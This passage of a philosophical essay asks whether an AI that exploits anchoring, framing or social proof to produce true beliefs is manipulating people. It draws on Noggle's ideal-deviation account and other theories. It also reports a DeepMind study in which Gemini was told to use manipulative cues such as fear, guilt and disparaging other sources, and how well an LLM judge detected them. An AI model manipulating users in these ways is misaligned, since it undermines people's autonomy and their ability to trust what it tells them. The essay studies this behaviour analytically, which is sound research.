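Because of the "or" in the condition about biases, a true statement can still count as manipulation. The paper's catalogue of persuasive mechanisms also includes all three of our cues. It lists anchoring and framing as ways of altering the environment in which someone chooses, which El-Sayed and colleagues rate as an intermediate risk. They put social conformity pressure in a higher-risk group with gaslighting and threats. Their description of it includes statements about what most other people do, which are very close to the reminder in SOCIAL PROOF.

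Not every use of a cue in the catalogue is manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that every speaker has to structure information somehow. One example they give of manipulation is a structure that uses biases to hide the most relevant facts or distract from them. FRAME does neither, because the listener gets the actual rate of side effects.

### Whether the influence has to do damage

Kenton and colleagues knowingly include influence that is good for the person in their definition of manipulation. They discuss a philosophical account that requires the faulty mental state to be typically against the person's interests, but they don't adopt that requirement. One of their examples is a graphic image of what smoking does to the body, which may bypass a smoker's deliberation and also save their life. They would rather know about such influence than miss it, and they take no position on whether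 manipulation is always wrong. They admit that the definition may be too broad, since it could cover a sad story, a plot twist, or a joke that works by making the audience briefly believe something false.

On this reading, "manipulative" describes behavior that someone should examine. That is a reasonable use of the word in safety research, but it makes a positive result for ANCHOR only weak evidence that the tutor did anything wrong.

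If a definition of manipulation required harm, whether the three cases qualified would depend on what counts as harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Assuming that it is better to be right about vaccines, the climate and the United Nations, none of the three listeners was harmed in this sense, so none was manipulated. But Carroll and colleagues also consider the view that even a beneficial manipulation does harm, because it overrides the person's autonomy. On that view, all three cases could be harmful.

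The European Union's AI Act has its own harm requirement, prohibiting manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Slightly improving someone's guess about the membership of the United Nations falls far short of significant harm. At the other extreme, some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reject this definition, partly because software that teaches mathematics would then count as manipulative.

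El-Sayed and colleagues' condition about decision-making is harder to apply. If a cue cancels out an error that the listener was already making, it arguably improves her decision. But damage to autonomy alone is enough to meet the condition, and they tend to treat exploiting a bias as damaging in itself. They distinguish process harm, which comes from the way a system persuades someone, from outcome harm, which comes from what she then believes or does. On this view, manipulation always involves process harm but may not lead to outcome harm. ANCHOR and SOCIAL PROOF would then count as manipulative to the extent that they rely on bias, even if the result is good. A stricter reading would require evidence that the listener now reasons worse, and the test cases contain none.

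### What Google DeepMind measured

Akbulut and colleagues based nine studies on this distinction, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third of them then read cards that favored one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five turns with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of these people, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, and for the other half it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

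The measure of process harm was propensity, the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear and social conformity pressure. Another language model checked replies for these cues, but only in the public policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8 percent when they did not.

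The measure of outcome harm was efficacy, or how often people changed their beliefs or behavior compared with those who read the cards. The table shows the percentage of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the side the cards or the model favored. The percentages are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' counts.

| Topic | Cards | Model without manipulation instructions | Model with manipulation instructions |
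|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

The two versions of the model differed significantly only in health. On public policy, telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but did not detectably change more people's beliefs. Some cues may have backfired. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

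This evaluation would register a push toward a true belief but would not show that the belief was true. Efficacy measures movement toward whichever side the researchers assigned. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the policy questions, such as whether Britain should invest in high-speed rail, have no agreed answer. A participant persuaded by a sound argument counts the same as one the model frightened into a mistake. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, and they could not ethically have done participants real harm to measure it.

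Propensity does not depend on the truth either, but it would miss most of our cases. The eight cues do not include anchoring or framing, and Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation. SOCIAL PROOF might register as conformity pressure, although a single accurate reminder is a borderline example. A tutor that relied on ANCHOR and one that gave excellent arguments could therefore both score high on efficacy and show no manipulative cues.

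### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener starts with a credence of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) in a true claim. She then sees evidence that is 16 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 16). If she followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, she would multiply her odds by 16 and reach 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.8.

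This listener underreacts to the evidence, as most people did with Tversky and Kahneman's urns. She gives it half its proper weight in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up. Half the logarithm of 16 is the logarithm of 4, so she multiplies her odds by 4 instead of 16 and ends up at even odds, a credence of 0.5.

The AI now adds a cue that contains no new information but multiplies her odds by 4. Her odds become 4 to 1, which is a credence of 0.8. The cue fails a process test because the whole increase from 0.5 to 0.8 is excess shift, but it passes an endpoint test because 0.8 is the credence the evidence supports.

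The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. If *p* is the credence that the evidence supports and *q* is the listener's credence, the distance in bits is

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

It is zero when the two are equal. The table shows what the same cue does in three situations.

| Situation | Supported by the evidence | Credence before cue | Credence after cue | Distance before | Distance after |
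|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, listener underreacts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| True claim, unbiased listener | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.17 |
| False claim, listener underreacts | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.20 |

The unbiased listener was already at 0.8, so the cue makes her overconfident. In the last row, the listener starts with a credence of 0.8 in a false claim and sees evidence that is 16 times as likely if the claim is false. She should drop to 0.2, but she underreacts and stops at 0.5. The cue, now used in favor of the false claim, returns her to 0.8, where she started.

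An endpoint test's result also depends on whether it compares credences with the truth or with the evidence. If it uses the truth, a credence of 0.94 in any true claim is better than 0.8, so making the unbiased listener overconfident passes the test. That seems wrong, at least if we want people to be as sure as they have reason to be.

A speaker who can't tell the listeners apart has to use the cue on all of them or none. With these numbers and a true claim, using it on everyone reduces the average distance only if more than about 37 percent of listeners underreact. Even if all of them underreact, using the cue does more harm than good if the speaker backs the false side in more than about 23 percent of cases.

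A second, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 would also have moved the underreacting listener from 0.5 to 0.8. It would have been safer than the cue, because such evidence appears only one sixteenth as often when the claim is false as when it is true, while the cue is available either way.

### Why designers might prefer a rule that ignores the truth

An auditor can apply a rule against exploiting biases with little more than the transcript, while an endpoint test also requires knowing what the evidence supports and what the listener believed beforehand. El-Sayed and colleagues give similar practical reasons for focusing on process. They argue that people agree more readily that manipulation is bad than about which outcomes are bad, and that the same persuasion can affect people differently. An AI that persuades someone to count calories may help him reach a healthy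 weight, or may harm him if he is already underweight. They also expect that preventing manipulation will prevent many bad outcomes, because people tend to make worse choices when a system exploits their biases.

I think the worked example illustrates a further reason. A rule that allowed cues for true claims would in practice allow them for whatever the AI believed. An AI that was confidently wrong would use them just as freely, because it would see no reason to stop.

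In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI committed not to let anyone use them for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". The commitment makes no exception for manipulation that leads people to true beliefs. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on the character of its Claude models, relies mainly on judgement rather than fixed rules. Anthropic grants that specific rules can make a model's behavior "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but warns that models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw.

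Auditing a process rule is still not easy. The language model that Akbulut and colleagues used to count cues was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples. On harder cases, it matched human labels only 57 percent of the time, and the human labelers did not agree well with the experts either. Most of these cues have no fixed wording that an auditor could search for.

The AI can follow the rule with little loss in ANCHOR and SOCIAL PROOF by leaving the cue out. The tutor can ask for an estimate without mentioning a number, and the fact-checker can present evidence about the climate. In FRAME, the AI cannot report the risk without some frame, and the wording has an effect even if a rule forbids the AI to choose it for that effect. In the earlier illustration, a developer who made the AI always report the number of people harmed would leave the listener at 0.75, although the figure supports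 0.90.

A more sensible rule would let the AI choose the wording that people are most likely to understand correctly. El-Sayed and colleagues leave room for this, since they hold that rational persuasion has to suit its audience and that arguments in unintelligible jargon don't qualify. But judging whether people have understood the wording correctly requires knowing what they should conclude from the figure, so a rule about framing, at least, can't completely ignore the beliefs people end up with.

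### Whether there is a line to draw

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the ordinary distinction between guidance and manipulation is incoherent because it depends on a mistaken picture of free will. When Bob tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, we feel that the action came from Bob's will and not from Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as uncaused, but everything Ahmed wants has causes, including his biology, his upbringing and what other people have told him. The better an AI can predict how Ahmed will respond to each thing it might say, the harder it is to identify a choice that is purely his own.

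Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they dislike. A capable AI might do the same, steering people wherever it wanted and counting all of it as helpful advice.

The obvious repairs also have problems. Forbidding an AI to change what people want would stop it from telling them many true things, because true information often changes what people want. Requiring it not to care what people end up believing would make it bad at explaining anything difficult, because a good explainer notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying until she understands. This is a strong objection to any definition that would count the three test cases as manipulation merely because the AI aims at a particular belief.

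The best reply is to give up the ordinary concept and keep a more precise one that serves some of the same purposes. For beliefs, we can ask whether the influence would have worked just as well if the claim had been false. In the worked example, the cue would have worked just as well, but the evidence would probably not have turned up. This test does not require an uncaused will, and it makes sense even if the AI could predict the listener's every response. We can predict exactly what a thermometer will read and still say that it responds to the temperature. The test also does not require the AI to be indifferent to what the listener believes, so a persistent teacher who uses good evidence passes.

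The reply has two limits. An AI could present only the facts that favor its side, and each might pass the test even though the selection misleads. The test also doesn't cover a person's basic goals, which are Byrnes's main concern, because goals have no obvious counterpart to evidence. Beliefs can affect goals, so the two are hard to separate in practice. But ANCHOR, FRAME and SOCIAL PROOF all target beliefs about matters of fact, which can be compared with evidence.

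## Manipulation as making someone fall short of an ideal

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the direction in which an influencer tries to move someone, whatever the technique. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) begins with examples that include a swindler who poses as a police officer, Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, and a man who sulks until his friend gives in. Only the swindler lies, but Noggle argues that all three try to lead somebody astray.

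Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with its own ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them only when they are relevant to the situation. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and make things stand out in proportion to their importance. On his view, to manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Philosophers usually call this the trickery account.

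A true remark can be manipulative in this sense. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off. She is already worried about this, and he hopes the anxiety will make her easier to bully. The possible layoffs have nothing to do with that decision, so he is trying to give them more weight in her thinking than they deserve.

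People often disagree about which facts are relevant or which emotion suits a situation, so it matters whose view of the ideals counts. Noggle chooses the influencer's because he wants manipulation to work like lying, where someone who says something she believes is false is lying even if it is true. This choice also lets people know whether they are manipulating someone, which they need to know to obey a rule against it.

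It follows that no technique is manipulative in itself. Noggle uses the term "non-rational counselling" for cases where a speaker describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering the importance the speaker thinks it has. The same description would be manipulation if the speaker thought the suffering had no bearing on the listener's decision. Noggle therefore rejects any definition of manipulation that lists forbidden techniques, which would rule out defining it by a list of cognitive biases.

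### The right answer for a bad reason

The ideal-deviation view still seems, at first, to imply that using a bias to produce a true belief is manipulation. Noggle counts drawing someone's attention to a red herring as manipulation, even when the red herring is true, because it puts something irrelevant into her reasoning. The number in ANCHOR seems to be a red herring to the extent that the learner does not take it as a hint, so she ends up near the right answer partly for a bad reason.

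Other philosophers focus on the bad reasons a manipulator gives. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". Noggle considers her view nearly parallel to his own when it comes to beliefs. The encyclopedia also describes Massimo Renzo's account of manipulated action, which explicitly covers people who do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. If the same holds for belief, getting someone to believe something true for the wrong reason can still be manipulation.

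But Noggle's main examples of manipulated belief end in error. Iago's red herrings convince Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him. These examples don't tell us what to say when a red herring leads to the truth, because the belief then does well by one standard and badly by another. It helps to separate three ideals for belief:

- The belief is true.
- The belief fits the person's evidence, so that she is as confident as the evidence warrants.
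- The person holds the belief because of that evidence.

A belief can meet some of these ideals without the others. A player who draws four red balls and one white from an urn should be fairly confident that most of the balls in it are red. If most are actually white, her belief fits her evidence but is false. Or suppose a detective has the guilty butler's fingerprints on the knife, but believes he did it only because she dislikes butlers. Her belief is true and fits her evidence, but isn't based on it.

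The ideals of truth and fit test the belief a person ends up with, while the ideal about its basis tests how the person came to hold it. Noggle's paper names only truth and relevance as ideals for belief, so it doesn't settle what happens when they conflict.

### Judith and Arthur

In Grundmann's example, a bias made Judith ignore good evidence for a truth until Arthur used a second bias to cancel the first. Her new belief meets the ideals of being true and fitting the evidence, but the evidence still isn't why she holds it. The same trick might have worked just as well to make her believe a falsehood.

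Whether this is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. If manipulating people means getting them to hold beliefs that fall short of an ideal, Arthur has manipulated Judith, because her new belief has a bad basis. But Noggle explains in a footnote that a manipulator tries to make people fall *further* short than they already do, since few of us have ideal beliefs. Judith's old and new opinions each rest on a bias, so Arthur has left her no worse by the third ideal, and he has brought her closer to the other two. He has therefore not manipulated her under the comparative definition.

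Noggle's treatment of desire supports this reading. According to Noggle, a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs about what to do is practicing therapy, not manipulation. The match is enough, even though the patient doesn't acquire the desires by thinking about her reasons. Arthur's nudge does for Judith's belief roughly what conditioning does for the patient's desires.

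The defence of Arthur depends on Judith's starting point. In the earlier worked example, the cue brought the unbiased listener closer to the truth but made her overconfident, with no evidence to support the extra confidence. In *Manipulation and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that develops Noggle's account, Dunstan (2023) holds that intending someone to fall short of one ideal is enough for manipulation, even if she comes closer to another. On that view, a speaker who knowingly did this to the unbiased listener would be manipulating her, although the same cue might be harmless advice for Judith.

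Most people are probably somewhere between these two. They respond to evidence, but too weakly, like the listener in the worked example who gave it half its proper weight, so that the cue supplied the other half of the change. Whether the cue moved her away from the third ideal depends on how we measure it:

- We could ask how much of her change of mind the evidence explains. Before the cue, it explained all of it, and afterwards only half. By this measure, the cue made her worse.
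- We could ask how strongly she responds to evidence. She gave it half its proper weight before the cue and still does. By this measure, nothing has changed.

The measure based on explanation seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by believing something for a reason. If we use it, the defence of Arthur covers only listeners whose evidence does nothing to explain their belief. That would be a small group, since even the people who underestimated the urn evidence shifted their beliefs in the right direction.

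There is also some uncertainty about what to compare the new belief with. Noggle's footnote compares it with the person's existing beliefs. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, states Noggle's view differently, as influence that makes attitudes conform less closely to the ideals than they otherwise would. Suppose Judith was going to meet a friend the next day who could have got her to look at the evidence properly. Arthur's nudge leaves her no worse than she was, but worse than she would have been, because she now has no reason to raise the subject with her friend. If Arthur knew about the friend, his nudge would count as manipulation by Werner's wording but not by Noggle's.

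The choice between these wordings matters when a speaker has several ways to persuade someone. Grundmann mentions the milder intervention of directing Judith's attention to the relevant evidence so that she responds to it. If that would have worked, she could have met all three ideals. Arthur may say that without him she would have gone on believing a falsehood. But "without him" could mean that he stayed silent or that he tried something better, and Werner's wording allows either reading. Grundmann avoids the problem by supposing that Arthur reasonably expects further reasons to have no effect. Real speakers would need some evidence that further reasons would fail before they could use this as an excuse.

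### Giving a fact its proper weight

*Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) later applied Noggle's view to nudges that make a fact or option stand out more without adding information. On this view, such a nudge is manipulative if it makes a fact stand out more than its true relevance and importance warrant, but not if it merely highlights something true and important. Jack's reminder about the layoffs would be manipulative by this standard.

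Dunstan applies similar reasoning to the photographs of diseased organs on cigarette packs. Many smokers already know the risks, so they learn little from the pictures. But the harm lies years ahead and is easy to ignore, particularly for young people. Dunstan concludes that the pictures make a relevant fact stand out as it should. The argument would not cover a picture horrible enough to make smokers think they would probably die within the year, because it would give the risk too much weight.

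For beliefs, this test is close to asking whether there is any excess shift, and it gives a similar answer for the unbiased listener. For Judith, the answer depends on Arthur's method. If he gets her to notice evidence she has been ignoring, she gives it more of the weight it deserves. But if he makes her dislike the people who disagree with him, she gives weight to something irrelevant, even if she ends up with the right credence. So the 2018 test is stricter than the comparative wording alone, if we apply it to each fact separately and not just to the final belief.

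In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defends a broader theory, the Mistake Account, on which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The revision is mainly meant to explain why pressure such as nagging and emotional blackmail is manipulative. The older account had trouble explaining this because such pressure doesn't obviously give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle now says that it works by getting people to choose akratically, that is, against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake, though not one about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure works this way.

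The new theory puts more emphasis on how an influence works, which could count against Arthur. Judith's conclusion is correct, but if she reached it by treating her dislike of someone as evidence, she made a mistake on the way, and Arthur's method depends on her making it. Her two mistakes cancel out, but it doesn't obviously follow that he induced none. According to the encyclopedia, Noggle also allows a version of the account based on tracking reasons. On that version, Judith's response looks even more like a mistake, since she is tracking Arthur's choice of cue rather than her reasons.

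Even so, Arthur may have done nothing wrong on balance. According to the publisher's description of the book, Noggle holds that manipulation is presumptively immoral because mistakes are bad, but that extreme situations can justify it. In the 1996 paper, Noggle considers someone who leads another person into a bad state as a step toward an ideal one. Noggle calls this manipulation, and says that whether it is permissible depends partly on how important the final state is and how bad the intermediate one is. Correcting a trivial error about the United Nations would hardly be important enough to justify manipulation.

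### Whether it matters that the truth is good for her

Anne Barnhill accepts most of the ideal-deviation view, but her 2014 definition adds that the person must fall short of an ideal in a way that typically does not serve her interests, or probably does not in the situation at hand. In one of her examples, which Dunstan discusses, a political adviser thinks reelection would be good for the President but worries that he isn't trying hard enough. The President went to Yale and can't stand Princeton graduates, so the adviser reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. The rivalry is childish, but it gets the President to do what is good for him, and Barnhill does not think the adviser manipulates him.

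Leading a listener to the truth can still be manipulative under this condition, because the condition concerns how she falls short. True beliefs are usually good for people, but letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate is typically bad for them, as when a crossed-out price leads a shopper to overpay. The word "typically" could therefore make ANCHOR manipulative even though this learner benefits. But the same influence can be described more narrowly, as being influenced by a number from a tutor who knows the answer and wants the learner to learn it, and that is typically good for people. Barnhill does not specify how narrowly to describe the influence.

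A true belief can also be bad for the person who holds it. Suppose the listener in SOCIAL PROOF lives among people who reject climate science. If she comes to accept it, she may lose friends, while her opinion will make almost no difference to the climate. If she also falls short of some ideal, the AI's reminder could then be manipulation under Barnhill's condition because of who her friends are, which is a strange reason to call it manipulation.

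Dunstan rejects the condition for a related reason. If the adviser had lied, and the President's opponent had never been near Princeton, the false belief would help the President just as much, but the adviser would clearly have manipulated him. In another of Dunstan's examples, someone persuades a heavy smoker who loves conspiracy theories to quit by telling him that nicotine makes people easier for the government to control. The smoker is better off but has still been tricked. These cases suggest that benefit and truth are separate defences, so a speaker who leads someone to a true belief can't rely on the benefit alone.

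### A speaker who cares only about the truth

Noggle uses the influencer's own ideals as the standard, which creates a further problem. Suppose a speaker sincerely thinks that truth is the only ideal for belief, and she uses anchors and flattering photographs to spread whatever she takes to be true. On his account, she could never manipulate anyone this way, because she never tries to move anyone away from the ideal as she sees it. An AI trained only to make people's final beliefs accurate might be a speaker of this kind, if it makes sense to say that it has a view of the ideals.

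Noggle accepts verdicts like this. On his account, a sincere racist who stirs up fear of another group is not manipulating anyone, although we can condemn him for his racism. Dunstan quotes a more difficult counterexample from Jason Hanna, in which a cult leader uses the usual dubious recruiting tactics but sincerely believes that they help people see the truth. Hanna thinks the leader is still a manipulator and concludes that we should judge influence by objective ideals.

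If the ideal is set by an objective standard of truth, some honest teachers count as manipulators. Doctors once taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids. This was false, so by that standard they led the apprentices away from the ideal. Dunstan points out that it would be absurd to call these doctors manipulators.

Dunstan's solution is to make the ideals objective but apply them according to the influencer's own beliefs. Everyone's beliefs should be true, but whether a teacher manipulates depends on what the teacher thinks is true. On this view, the old doctors did not manipulate. But nobody can escape the charge of manipulation by dropping an ideal altogether. Dunstan imagines a Casanova who thinks people should believe whatever makes them attractive to their current love interest, so he is a Marxist one month and a traditionalist the next. Even he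 would object if a car dealer lied to him about a car's mileage, which suggests that he does recognize truth as a standard.

This reply works against the truth-only speaker if the ideals that bind everyone include one about relevance or about the basis of a belief. She deliberately puts a number she knows is irrelevant to the question into the listener's reasoning. But the argument from the car dealer doesn't easily apply to her, because she might well thank someone who used an anchor to give her an accurate belief.

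Another defence of the ideal starts from the truth-only speaker's own interests. She also has to form beliefs when nobody well-meaning is around to steer her, and an anchor feels the same whether it comes from a good tutor or a crook. So even if she ultimately cares only about truth, she has reason to want her beliefs to depend on evidence, and therefore reason to respect the same interest in other people. But this defence makes the third ideal look like a means to the first, so it would be weaker if listeners could be sure that everyone who influenced them was reliable.

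Werner would instead restrict which views of the ideal an influencer may rely on, by requiring the influencer to have made some effort to see things from the other person's position. The tutor in ANCHOR would have to consider whether the learner wants to get better at estimating or just wants a decent number. This seems reasonable to ask of a tutor, but it would excuse the truth-only speaker whenever her listeners cared as little about reasons as she does.

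Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a different difficulty, about what such speakers intend. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level wants students to eat salad. He does not want them to choose it for a bad reason, and at most accepts this as a side effect. If manipulation requires trying to make someone fall short of an ideal, he is not manipulating the students.

"Side effect" seems too weak a term for the number's pull on the learner in ANCHOR, since the tutor's plan would fail if she ignored the number. But Klenk has a point, because the tutor doesn't need the pull to be irrational. Its aim would be met just as well if she took the number as a hint. The tutor intends the number to influence her but may not care whether she treats it as evidence.

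Klenk takes this as a reason to define manipulation by the influencer's carelessness about reasons. Dunstan keeps the ideals but widens the intention requirement, so that people also manipulate someone when they influence her without trying to avoid making her fall short. In Dunstan's example, a busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is vegan without knowing or caring whether it is, and it turns out to contain butter. Under the wider definition, the waiter would have manipulated the customer even if the soup had been vegan, because he would still have taken no care. The definition is probably too wide, since people often pass on good evidence without thinking about the listener's ideals, but it does cover a tutor that will use any number that works.

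### Verdicts on the three cases

The table shows how the cue in each test case affects the listener according to each ideal. The baseline for ANCHOR is a tutor who asks for an estimate without mentioning a number. For FRAME it is the negative wording, and for SOCIAL PROOF it is no reminder.

| Case | Is the belief true? | Does it fit her evidence? | Does she hold it because of her evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
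| ANCHOR | Closer | Further away, unless she has good reason to trust the number | Further away, unless she takes the number as a hint |
| FRAME | Closer | Probably closer | Probably closer |
| SOCIAL PROOF | Closer | Closer if the post had made her too doubtful, otherwise further away | No worse if she treats the majority as evidence, worse if she wants to fit in |

If truth is the only ideal, none of the three cases is manipulation. The other ideals separate them, and ANCHOR falls furthest short of those ideals because the learner shifts her estimate too far, unless she trusts the tutor's number much more than her own guess. The tutor's best defence is that the learner's own guess would have been careless and that what she already knew about Africa supported a lower figure. The anchor would then have done for her what Arthur did for Judith.

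FRAME does not make listeners fall short of any of the ideals if, as in the earlier illustration, the positive wording leaves them close to the credence that the figure supports. Their belief then rests mostly on the figure, whereas the negative wording causes alarm that the figure does not justify. The verdict would change if the audience heard "999 of 1,000" and concluded that the vaccine could not harm anyone.

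Whether SOCIAL PROOF is manipulation depends on the listener. If the post had made her forget a fact she considers evidence, the reminder resembles the milder help that Grundmann mentions, and it is not manipulation by any of the three ideals. If she was already as confident as she should be, the reminder makes her overconfident, and an AI that expected this would be manipulating her. An AI that sent the same reminder to everyone who read the post, without knowing or caring what they had believed beforehand, would not be trying to make anyone overconfident. It would not be manipulating them by Noggle's original definition, but it would be by Dunstan's.

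## Manipulation as bypassing reason, hiding the influence or not caring about reasons

On the ideal-deviation view, a manipulator tries to leave someone with a worse belief, desire or emotion. Other accounts define manipulation by how the influence works, or why the speaker chose it, rather than by its result. On these accounts, a speaker can count as manipulating a listener even when the listener's new belief is true and fits her evidence.

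### Going around someone's reasoning

Cass Sunstein treats an influence as manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influences that bypass reasoning from influences that counter it. A default that nobody notices bypasses reasoning. Peer pressure can counter it, as when a teenager correctly concludes that he shouldn't smoke but smokes anyway because his friends jeer at him.

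How much the bypassing account covers depends on how literally we take "bypass". Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would change behavior without any input from deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary manipulative tactics such as guilt trips don't bypass deliberation so completely. Neither do the three test cases, because each listener understands the words and thinks about the question.

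On a looser standard, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses conscious reasoning. As under Kenton and colleagues' similar condition, ANCHOR then counts as manipulation unless the learner takes the number as a hint, and FRAME is borderline. In SOCIAL PROOF, the reminder engages the listener's reasoning if she considers how much weight the majority's opinion deserves. If it works through her wish to fit in, it is closer to countering her reasoning.

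Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that the looser standard covers too much. People usually accept what a credible speaker tells them without deliberating, and nobody thinks a stranger manipulates us by telling us the way to the station. The standard also covers prompting someone to use a sensible heuristic. Someone who has heard of only one of two cities may reasonably guess that it is the larger, since people talk more about large cities, and a speaker who prompts that guess need not be manipulating anyone. Klenk adds that the standard covers too little, because charm and peer pressure don't obviously bypass reasoning.

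Manipulation by argument is the hardest counterexample to the bypassing account. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but learns that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters reason well throughout, so if she manipulates them, manipulation doesn't require bypassing reason.

One possible repair is to ask whether an influence makes someone's reasoning worse than it would otherwise have been. Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, distinguishes harnessing irrationality from subverting rationality. An influence harnesses irrationality if it works partly through an irrational process, and it subverts rationality if it leaves a person's decision-making less rational than it would have been. An influence that redirects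 an irrational process that would have operated anyway can harness irrationality without subverting rationality.

This explains why FRAME seems more innocent than ANCHOR. The listener in FRAME would have reacted to the wording of either version, so the AI at most uses that reaction. But the learner in ANCHOR would have had no number to react to if the tutor had just asked for an estimate. The tutor introduced the irrational process, and the tutor's only defence is that the learner's unaided guess would have been just as haphazard.

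### Hiding the influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In their definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, the person is not consciously aware of how someone is influencing her and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. It is unclear what has to be hidden, as it is with Carroll and colleagues' idea of covertness. Klenk points out that if how the message was produced is what has to be hidden, any text from an AI that didn't disclose it was an AI would be manipulative.

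If the mechanism is what matters, the test cases differ in how well it is hidden. The learner in ANCHOR can't easily find out how much the number has changed her estimate, because she never sees the estimate she would have made without it. The listener in FRAME can get the other version by subtracting 999 from 1,000, though she may not think to do so. The reminder in SOCIAL PROOF is hardly hidden, because it is fairly obvious why someone would tell us what most people think just as we are making up our minds.

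But manipulation can be obvious. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. The buyers may know exactly why the house smells of cookies and still find it more appealing. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator must at least hide the intention behind the influence, but a child who nags for a phone hides nothing. Klenk also objects to the definition on moral grounds. If manipulation has to be hidden, the obvious remedy is to train people to spot it, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

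The definition also implies that a speaker could avoid manipulating someone by announcing the cue. The philosopher Luc Bovens suspected that this would spoil the effect, because nudges "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) with 758 people, all either Carnegie Mellon alumni or readers of the *New York Times*. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that states which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form already had an answer ticked for five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. That answer was randomly set either to decline the treatment for the sake of comfort or to accept it to prolong life. Some people learned about the default before they started and others only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

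The table shows the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| What people knew when they chose | Default was comfort | Default was prolonging life | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the default | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| They learned of it beforehand | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| They learned of it afterwards and chose again | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |

More than half of the effect remained despite the warning. The disclosure also told people that others had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to read theirs as advice. Neither secrecy nor an implied recommendation can therefore explain the remaining gap of almost 10 points, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to the dispute over whether nudges are implicit recommendations. The rest of the effect is harder to interpret. Disclosing the default beforehand removed both the secrecy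 and the apparent recommendation, and the loss of either could have reduced the gap.

The choices were hypothetical, and among people who knew beforehand, the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of all five treatments. More than three quarters chose comfort as their overall goal whatever the default was. The default affected only their answers to the more specific questions, on which they may have had less settled opinions.

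Later research mostly supports the view that disclosure does little to weaken nudges. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behavior more than covert ones did. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, found that announcing an online default made people more likely to go along with it. But the advantage of disclosure disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at the few studies that included a group with no nudge, which best show how much of a nudge's effect survives disclosure. Also, 88 percent of their comparisons involved defaults, which can work partly through inertia, and inertia matters less for beliefs.

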